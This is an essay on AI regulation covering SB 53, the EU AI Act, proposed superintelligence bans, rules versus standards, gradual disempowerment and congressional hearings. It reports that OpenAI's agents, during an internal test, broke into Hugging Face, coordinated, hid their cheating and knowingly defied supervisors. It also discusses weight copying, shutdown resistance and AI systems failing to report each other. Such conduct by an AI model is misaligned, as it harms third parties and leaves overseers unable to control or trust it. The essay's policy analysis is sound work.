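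SB 53 covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents hid their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. The statute exempts behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no threshold for a "material" increase, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether a break-in at one company qualifies. If it did qualify and the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked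 the break-in to their agents, the report was due on 4 August.

The European duty leads to a different dispute, over whether an escape must cause harm to be reportable. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer, but those breaches aren't on the Act's list. On a narrow reading, the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms, so an escape that causes none of them isn't reportable. On a broad reading, the breaches are reportable in themselves, and OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report.

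Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that a voluntary code can't enlarge a duty in an act of parliament, while those who favor the broad one can point out that a five-day deadline for breaches would be pointless if companies could wait to see whether anybody got hurt. The Act's definition also refers to an AI *system*, meaning a model built into something people use, but the reporting duty falls on developers of *models*. It is therefore unclear how the duty applies to an unreleased model inside the company.

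Casar asked how often a company's models act outside their authorised boundary. Neither law clearly gives legislators that number. Most such events injure nobody, so a company could comply with SB 53 without ever reporting one.

The Risk Evaluation Act avoids the problem of deciding which events count, because a company's duty to take part in testing begins before any incident. Hawley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate, which sent it to the commerce committee. A company could check its training records against the threshold, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part in the tests. The bill's vaguer parts include its definition of loss of control, which may cover a misplaced bullet point. Vague wording suits these parts because they affect what the Department of Energy looks for and don't decide whether a company has broken the law.

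The superintelligence bill's pause also has a clear starting point. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately for systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would last until the new department had clear rules and was "fully staffed". Large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so on a literal reading the pause might never end.

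SB 53's future may depend on the vague phrase "generally applicable". Some members of Congress want to override state AI laws except those that fit this description. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court probably wouldn't put SB 53 in that category, because the law singles out AI companies. The institute says nobody can be certain whether many other state laws would qualify.

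### Does the superintelligence ban already apply?

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of tasks. A system that somebody could easily modify to do so would also count.

Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra, released the same day, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A separate provision drafted in the U.S. Senate defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most" cognitive tasks, which is almost the sponsors' wording for superintelligence. If Astra met that definition, it was arguably superintelligence under the summary on the day the summary came out. But Brockman was promoting a product and may have had a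 different definition in mind.

The technology blogger Kunal Ganglani (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He wrote in October that nothing on the market met the definition, because the best models still failed tasks that a competent intern could handle. But a model can fail some of those tasks and still match people across a broad range of others.

Test results don't settle the disagreement, because the two sides can read them differently. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Experts answered 65 per cent of questions in their own fields correctly, while skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent right, even with access to the web. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent, which was better than the skilled non-experts but far below the experts. In 2024 leading models outscored the experts too.

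The results for OpenAI's research agents are more mixed. Someone could argue that the ban applies by citing their 79 per cent success rate at monitoring training runs, or that it doesn't by citing their 25 per cent rate for code that serves models. Without human success rates on the same tasks, neither figure shows whether the agents matched people.

To decide whether a leading model of late 2026 meets the definition, a court would have to make several choices that the phrase leaves open:

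| What the court must decide | A choice that favours applying the ban | A choice that favours not applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Educated adults | The best specialists in each field |
| What is "a broad range"? | Examinations, programming and many research tasks | Nearly all mental work, including projects that last months |
| What counts as a match? | An equal average score | Equal reliability, without help |
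| What is an easy modification? | Any tools or computing power the developer could add | A change that an ordinary customer could make |

The last row can change the score a model has in law. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, within the organisers' spending limit. With about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent, above the organisers' 85 per cent target for their main prize. If extra compute counts as an easy modification, the higher score would legally apply to the lower-compute version too.

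A prosecutor could use the readings in the middle column to argue credibly that the ban covers several models on sale today. A defence lawyer could use those in the right-hand column to argue, also credibly, that it covers none.

The bill's wording seems to have become stricter by the time its sponsors introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan, it now covers a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Suppose a model was better than people at 40 of 100 kinds of mental work, equal at 15 and worse at 45. The September summary would cover it, because it would match or exceed people at 55, which is surely a broad range. The introduced version wouldn't, because the model would beat people at only 40. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, sets a much higher bar and uses "superintelligence"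 only for AI that can surpass humans at *all* cognitive tasks. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), didn't say how many tasks and described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Much of the public argument may therefore be between people who have different bans in mind.

There is no official list of 100 tasks, so a drafter could make almost any model pass or fail by choosing how to divide the tasks, for example by counting "mathematics" as one task and each kind of manual planning as a separate one.

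### One precursor is enough

The argument over the main definition may not matter much in practice, because the bill would also ban any system with even one of six precursor characteristics. One of these is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason notes that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw those models.

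Here too a company could contest the wording. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to the use of AI in research, and somebody has to decide whether a doubling counts as "greatly". "Automate" isn't much clearer. A washing machine automates laundry even though somebody has to fold the clothes. By that standard OpenAI's agents already automate research, but they don't if automating the process means doing all of it without people.

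Other characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A program that plays poker well deceives humans by bluffing. A court would probably find a way to exclude it, perhaps because bluffing couldn't lead to superintelligence, but its ruling would then depend on "could lead to", the least testable words in the definition.

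The sponsors' documents from 3 September are also inconsistent about what happens to a model that can resist shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists systems able to subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. Under the summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that capability. A company that found the capability during a test would want to know whether it had to remove it or had already committed a crime, particularly since fear of prosecution might lead companies to stop testing.

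Sanders and Casar could answer that the bill's breadth is deliberate. They think the companies are already building something too dangerous, so a ban that covers today's most advanced models would be working as intended. That position is coherent, but the ban would be easier to debate and enforce if the bill named those models or described them by something a developer could measure.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a similar point from the side of people who want a ban. It criticises proposals that define forbidden AI as whatever might lead to human extinction, because regulation has to act before the harm. The bill partly avoids this objection because its other definition of superintelligence covers the *ability* to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, so an agency wouldn't have to wait for the event. But nobody can safely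 run a full test of that ability. The post recommends precise thresholds, like those in nuclear treaties that banned concrete precursors, together with strict liability, under which intent doesn't matter. Strict liability is tough but fair only if the threshold can be measured, because otherwise people could be held liable for crossing a line that nobody can locate.

### When an exact rule misses its purpose

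A precise rule can also fail. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced from 600 to 400. The A800 clearly complied with the rule, but almost everyone could tell that it defeated much of the rule's purpose.

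Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call this the governance misspecification problem. It occurs when a rule uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about, and the proxy stops tracking it. They borrowed the idea from AI safety research, where a system given a badly chosen measure of success may maximise the measure and neglect the task. Unlike a vague law, which leaves people unsure what to do, a misspecified law clearly tells them to do the wrong thing.

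Compute thresholds are the obvious case in AI. Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

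V3 therefore needed less than a tenth of Llama's compute but did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. On a difficult subset of GPQA, V3 scored 59 per cent and Llama scored 51. A rule that started at 10²⁵ operations would have covered Llama but not the stronger V3, and one that started at 10²⁶ would have covered neither.

Compute also becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 came into force would take about 10²⁵ by spring 2028, and a company could develop a model with that capability without reaching California's threshold. If progress has sped up since 2024, this will happen sooner.

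A company can deliberately widen the gap between a model's training compute and its capability. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model use more compute when it answers questions, which a count of training operations doesn't include. But before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use and has no model to test. For a duty that must begin before training, such as notifying a regulator, compute may therefore be more useful than a better measure that is available only afterwards.

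### What standards are good for

A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves someone to decide later whether the conduct was acceptable. Legal theorists have given good reasons for using standards, but people who argue that a law is unworkable tend to treat its standards as unfinished rules.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared their costs. A rule is expensive to write, because officials have to investigate the subject first. A standard is cheap to write but expensive to use, because companies pay for advice on what it means and courts have to work out its meaning case by case. What matters most is therefore how often the situation arises. If a rule costs R to write and r each time somebody applies it, and a standard costs S and s, then the rule is cheaper overall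 when the number of cases is greater than:

(R − S) / (s − r)

In an invented example, a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 a case to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $210,000 a case to apply. The rule is cheaper overall after 20 cases. If the technology changes so quickly that officials have to rewrite the rule every two years, the rule is cheaper only if more than 20 cases arise in that time.

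AI produces both frequent and rare situations. Agents send messages and delete files in enormous numbers, so a rule about which actions need an employee's approval would soon be worth the effort of writing it. Break-ins by a thousand coordinating agents are hopefully rare, and the next one may not resemble the last. For such events, a duty to take reasonable care could work better than a detailed rule based on the July incident.

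The consequences of a mistake complicate Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. A court applies a standard after the conduct, and compensation is little use if the harm is irreversible. Companies also have to predict what the court will decide. Some may give up useful work out of caution, and others may act recklessly on the chance that the case never reaches a judge.

Timothy Endicott, a philosopher of law, goes further in *The Value of Vagueness*. He argues that precision can itself be arbitrary, so a vague law may guide people better. For example, a legislature could forbid leaving a child under ten alone for more than 30 minutes, but a sensible nine-year-old may be fine for 40 minutes and a toddler beside a pond isn't safe for two. A law against "neglect" makes parents consider whether their own child is safe, which some might not do if they only had to keep within a time limit.

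The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to restart an evaluation after a security warning. A general duty to act with care would have covered what OpenAI's monitoring flagged in June and July 2026, whatever form the warning took, but a checklist might have had no entry for it.

But vague words guide people well only when those people share a lot of relevant experience. Most parents know what neglect looks like, and the judge in *Grayned* knew what a normal school day was like. AI developers, regulators and jurors have no similar shared understanding of what a superintelligence precursor is. Vagueness is therefore much easier to defend in "reasonable care", which courts have applied for generations, than in new terms such as "loss of control".

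### Letting an agency fill in the details

A legislature can write a broad standard into law and leave an agency to set the specific limits. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits that are "requisite to protect the public health". That phrase is too vague for a factory manager to work from, but the agency turned it into numbers, such as a 1997 ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the phrase gave the agency enough guidance.

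This answers most of the unworkability argument. With the agency's rule, companies know what to do, inspectors have something to measure, and a court can compare the rule with the statute's purpose. An agency can also fix a poorly specified proxy faster than Congress can. The Commerce Department took about a year to close the gap that had allowed exports of the A800, which it did by removing connection speed from its test.

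Congress has to delegate clearly, though. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts decide the best meaning of a statute themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. If a law bans superintelligence and leaves the term unclear, a judge may ultimately decide which models are illegal. If the law expressly lets an agency define the term within stated limits, the judge mainly checks that the agency stayed within those limits and reasoned properly.

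The superintelligence bill creates a department that could do some of this work. Roll Call reports that the department would write the development rules, review companies' plans before they build a system and approve public deployment. That would make the vague parts much more manageable, because a company with doubts could submit its plan and get an answer. But the department doesn't exist yet, and the pause would start without it. If a criminal ban also applied before anyone had written the details, the unworkability argument would apply to it in full.

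An agency needs authority as well as expertise. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary, so a company could ignore them without breaking the law, however precise they were. A court might still later treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

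The EU has combined the approaches more successfully, at least on paper. It presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act. DeepSeek's V3, at about a third of the threshold, could therefore come under the rules if the Commission found it capable enough. Small developers lose some certainty, because staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that they are exempt from the duties.

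This arrangement still depends on facts held mostly by the companies. An official can't designate an unreleased model without knowing that it exists, or choose a sensible limit on escapes if nobody has counted them. An agency can write a definition that Congress left out, but it can get missing records only if Congress has given it the power to demand them.

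## What general warnings achieve and what specific questions miss

Congress is more likely to give an agency the power to demand records when its members are worried, and a general warning can worry them faster than a table of test results. That is a reason to make general claims, but a claim can be general in two ways. It is broad if it covers many systems or companies, and vague if no agreed observation could settle it. A rule that every new car must be able to stop within a certain distance is broad but exact, whereas "This car feels unsafe" is vague even though it covers only one car. Several of the best arguments for general claims support making them broad, but not making them vague.

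### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Several Anthropic employees publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10 per cent.

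Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, Solender reported, but they wanted different things. Representative Ted Lieu of California was promoting a bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee, and Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A kill switch wouldn't slow AI development, and a select committee wouldn't slow it or make it safer until somebody acted on the committee's findings.

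The warning got attention. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) says that it drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, including from lawmakers who rarely take a forceful part in debates about AI. It is harder to show that the warning produced any of the proposals. The News International credits Coxon's post with getting three senators onto the same piece of legislation. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was working on such a bill, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Sanders and Casar had published the summary of their ban five days before Coxon's post. The break-in at Hugging Face was also already public, so some members may have been reacting to that.

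The warning also had drawbacks. One ranking member (the most senior minority-party member of a committee) told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. We can't tell from one anonymous lawmaker how common this reaction was. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, objected from the left that mass panic is "the most hostile setting for sound public policy", and asked why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws.

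Coxon's sentence is more specific than it looks, because part of it is about what AI developers believe. A committee could check that part by anonymously surveying employees of the leading companies about how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction before 2031. The results would show whether Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

A better argument for vagueness is that an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to publish an alarming test result, but can still say that he is alarmed. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interest. A vague warning like this can be a useful tip-off if somebody follows it up. The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, arranged for Coxon to appear on 5 October at a hearing on a package of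 AI bills, together with representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A council member there could ask Coxon which experiment worried him most, and ask the companies for the results.

### What gets a legislator's attention

There is experimental evidence on how to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. As Schiff and Schiff (2023) explain in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, each office received one of six messages at random. The messages varied in two ways:

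- **Content.** Some told a story about AI and some gave expert information. The rest, which served as the control, only described the think tank.
- **Framing.** Some emphasised technological competition and others emphasised ethics.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked a link to further material, registered for a webinar or attended one. Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and stories by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well.

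Not all the stories in the experiment were general. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. That story has a named victim, a particular technology and an event that anybody can look up. The experiment therefore supports telling legislators about cases, but it didn't test a bare warning that AI is out of control.

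Clicking on a message is also very different from voting for what it proposes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, so a message that attracts attention may still fail to persuade.

Broad concern often produces no policy, even after legislators have noticed a problem. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of how the US set its agenda for AI policy, found that broad statements about the ethics of AI often failed to become specific policies. One possible reason is that the available solutions weren't technically feasible. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees emphasized benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be cursory and unspecific.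 This imbalance could easily affect what legislators do next, because they can do more with a detailed account of how AI will help hospitals than with one sentence about bias.

### Dangers that belong to no single system

Some dangers would not show up in an inquiry into any one AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in more and more jobs. Most stories about losing control instead involve an AI system seizing power.

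Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society in which these systems didn't need people. They note that the share of US economic output that pays for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

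If AI can do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, people earn less and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge fall behind those that don't. The state could share out the wealth, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

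People can gradually lose control to AI systems even if no system disobeys anyone. Suppose 1,000 companies each hand another 2 per cent of their purchasing decisions to AI agents every year. A senator who questions any one of them will hear, truthfully, that its agents follow company policy and that little has changed since last year. After 25 years, the agents make half of these decisions. A law such as SB 53, which requires incident reports, wouldn't help, because there would be no incident to report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event.

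So a committee that asks only about particular deployments will miss this danger. But that is a reason to ask broader questions, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves want more measurement. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A senator could turn the last of these into a question about most of the economy:

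*In the year to 30 September 2026, US companies with annual revenue above $1 billion bought goods and services from other companies. What percentage of that spending did AI agents commit without an employee approving the particular purchase?*

This question covers every large company in the country and every AI agent they use, but Howard's clairvoyant could answer it with very little clarification. The figure probably isn't in any existing record. The Census Bureau, which already surveys businesses, could collect it every year. If the answer were 3 per cent in 2026 and 15 per cent in 2029, Congress would have evidence of a trend that no single company could show.

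Congress couldn't tell from the figure when to worry. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Some of the spending would also be harmless, since few people want to approve every purchase of printer paper.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold this way. He argues that in such scenarios feedback only makes things worse and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in real societies people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The process could therefore slow down, reverse or end in open conflict. The uproar over Coxon's post is a small example of this kind of reaction.

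Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. The disagreement is about whether opposition would grow faster than the companies' power. Annual figures on AI agents' unsupervised spending would help here too. If spending levelled off after public protests or a new law, that would support Jedlička, but if it kept rising despite both, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look more likely.

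### Regulating uses only

In 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked a Senate subcommittee for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The idea has considerable merit. A bank might use the same model to screen loan applicants and to summarise meetings, but only the loan decisions can unfairly deny somebody a mortgage. A lending rule can set fairness requirements for those decisions without restricting the meeting summaries.

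The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives the fullest defence in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he compares AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but somebody could build a dangerous medical device with either. He argues that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, cars and weapons, because we know what we want from each of them, but very little sense to regulate motors by horsepower. He would still put stricter duties on applications that reach 100 million people than on those that reach 100, and would require the largest platforms to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists.

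Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, is suspicious of this kind of narrowing. She studied the six hearings on oversight of AI that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Montgomery testified. She went through 15 hours of testimony, sorted passages of about three lines each into themes, and looked for beliefs that company witnesses and senators shared. She found three:

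| Shared belief | A company witness | A senator |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring enormous benefits | Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer, but couldn't yet | Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" |
| AI is inevitable | William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle" | Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" |
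| American AI serves American values | Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia warned against copying China's state-driven approach | Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy" |

She argues that these beliefs make light regulation seem the only sensible choice. If AI will cure cancer, its present harms seem acceptable, and if nobody can stop it, there is no point in trying. Montgomery's proposal fits this pattern because it would not regulate the technology itself. Leach's best evidence is in the first row, where Blumenthal left out Altman's caveat when he spoke at the next hearing.

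Her evidence that the senators learned these beliefs from the industry is weaker. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, so he can't have picked it up from Dally, who used it in his testimony at the third. Coons also spoke before Gupta. Blumenthal asked for a new agency and co-sponsored the Risk Evaluation Act even though he believed AI is inevitable.

Leach's count of witnesses is also inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix names 21, but she later describes industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". In the appendix, she labels eight people only as tech industry, which is 38 per cent. Adding three with both that label and another, and two who had left the industry, makes 13, or 62 per cent. But that larger group includes Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and is hardly an industry representative.

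Leach shows that senators largely accepted sweeping claims about benefits, but she doesn't compare this with how closely they examined claims about risk. Some of the warnings were just as vague. Altman feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways. A committee could treat both kinds of claim alike by also asking Altman which drugs now in clinical trials his company's models helped to discover, and what the models contributed.

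The best argument against regulating only uses comes from the incident at Hugging Face. Ng's statement classes an unreleased AI system that a company is still testing as technology. The system becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules for applications alone would not have covered them. A supporter of Ng's approach could reply that breaking into computers is already illegal, but a law against hacking doesn't regulate how a company runs its tests. The companies that build internal models also benefit most from leaving them out of the rules.

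Broad fears can benefit companies too. Ng says large firms exaggerate the dangers of AI to get licensing rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Wimbish and Dayen, who have little else in common with him, worry that a slowdown would let the biggest companies coordinate as a cartel. Companies can profit from either framing, so a committee can't choose between them by asking who gains.

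Leach's criticism is a good reason to consider the whole industry, including who controls it and how much energy it uses. But it doesn't support asking vague questions, because her complaint that the shared beliefs don't rest on "contestable evidence" also applies to the claim that "AI is out of control".

### Putting numbers on a catastrophe

Ng also shows how to make a very broad fear more specific. He objects that most arguments for human extinction amount to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He would instead list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. His example is an AI takeover that causes extinction within 100 years:

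| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it | Less than 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1% |

Multiplying the upper limits gives one chance in 10 million. Ng presents the calculation as an illustration and admits that his assumptions are debatable.

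The second step looks the most doubtful. Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI system that could plan humanity's destruction would probably be good at hiding the plan, and the systems watching it might be copies of the same model with the same faults. OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another in the incident at Hugging Face. Raising the second estimate to 50 per cent and the third to 10 per cent gives a result of one in 20,000, 500 times higher. Ng's three steps also describe only one route to extinction.

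Ng's method makes these objections to his numbers possible. Two witnesses who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone may get no further. If both fill in the table, a senator can see that they disagree mainly about whether AI systems would report each other, and can ask an evaluator to test that.

### Speeches and questions

Members of Congress often make speeches in hearings, even when specific questions might be more useful. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) measured this habit in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. She had online workers compare pairs of paragraphs from members' statements and pick the one that sounded more like grandstanding. She used their choices to train a statistical model, which scored about a million statements from 0 to 100. On paragraphs the model hadn't seen, its scores agreed fairly well with the workers' judgments, with a correlation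 of 0.70.

Park counts a statement as grandstanding if it praises or denounces somebody, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. Even a precise question can therefore be grandstanding if the member only wants to humiliate the witness. She found that the same member grandstands more when in the minority. The gap was about 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points under unified government, when the majority party also holds the presidency. She attributes this to members making speeches when they can't pass laws.

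Voters may reward grandstanding speeches. Park, in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), found that when a member's average grandstanding score rose by 10 points, their share of the vote in the next election tended to be 0.7 percentage points higher. Members who were more successful at passing laws did not clearly gain votes, but they received more money from political action committees. Park cautions that these are correlations. They help explain why general claims are common in hearings, but they don't show that such claims lead to better laws.

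Grandstanding also varies with the subject of a hearing. In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found that grandstanding scores were about 0.65 points higher in hearings about a problem than in hearings about a proposed solution, and about 1.4 points higher than in hearings about how an existing policy was working. These differences are small. Hearings on science and technology had the lowest average scores, but the data end in 2016, long before AI became an election issue.

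Research on witnesses suggests that committees should not skip general hearings and go straight to bills. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. It measures analytical information, meaning statements about a policy that could be shown to be false, which it estimates from the proportion of certain keywords in each witness's testimony. Government officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens were among the lowest. In a testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used around 32 more of these keywords than a citizen. Keywords are a rough guide, since a witness can talk about estimates without giving one.

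Committees invited more officials and researchers to hearings that weren't about a particular bill. For hearings on a bill, they turned more to trade associations, unions and other membership groups, whose support or opposition could decide the bill's fate. A broad hearing held early may therefore bring more speeches from committee members but better information from witnesses. That is a good reason to hold one before drafting a law, as long as committee members ask the officials and researchers specific questions.

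Writing those questions takes expertise, which Congress has cut. Until 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that after a new Republican majority abolished the office, the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal expertise invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. The ranking member who dismissed Coxon's warning told Solender that it would be "a waste" for committee staff to learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do that work. That division of labour would be sensible if Congress gave the select committee enough technical staff.
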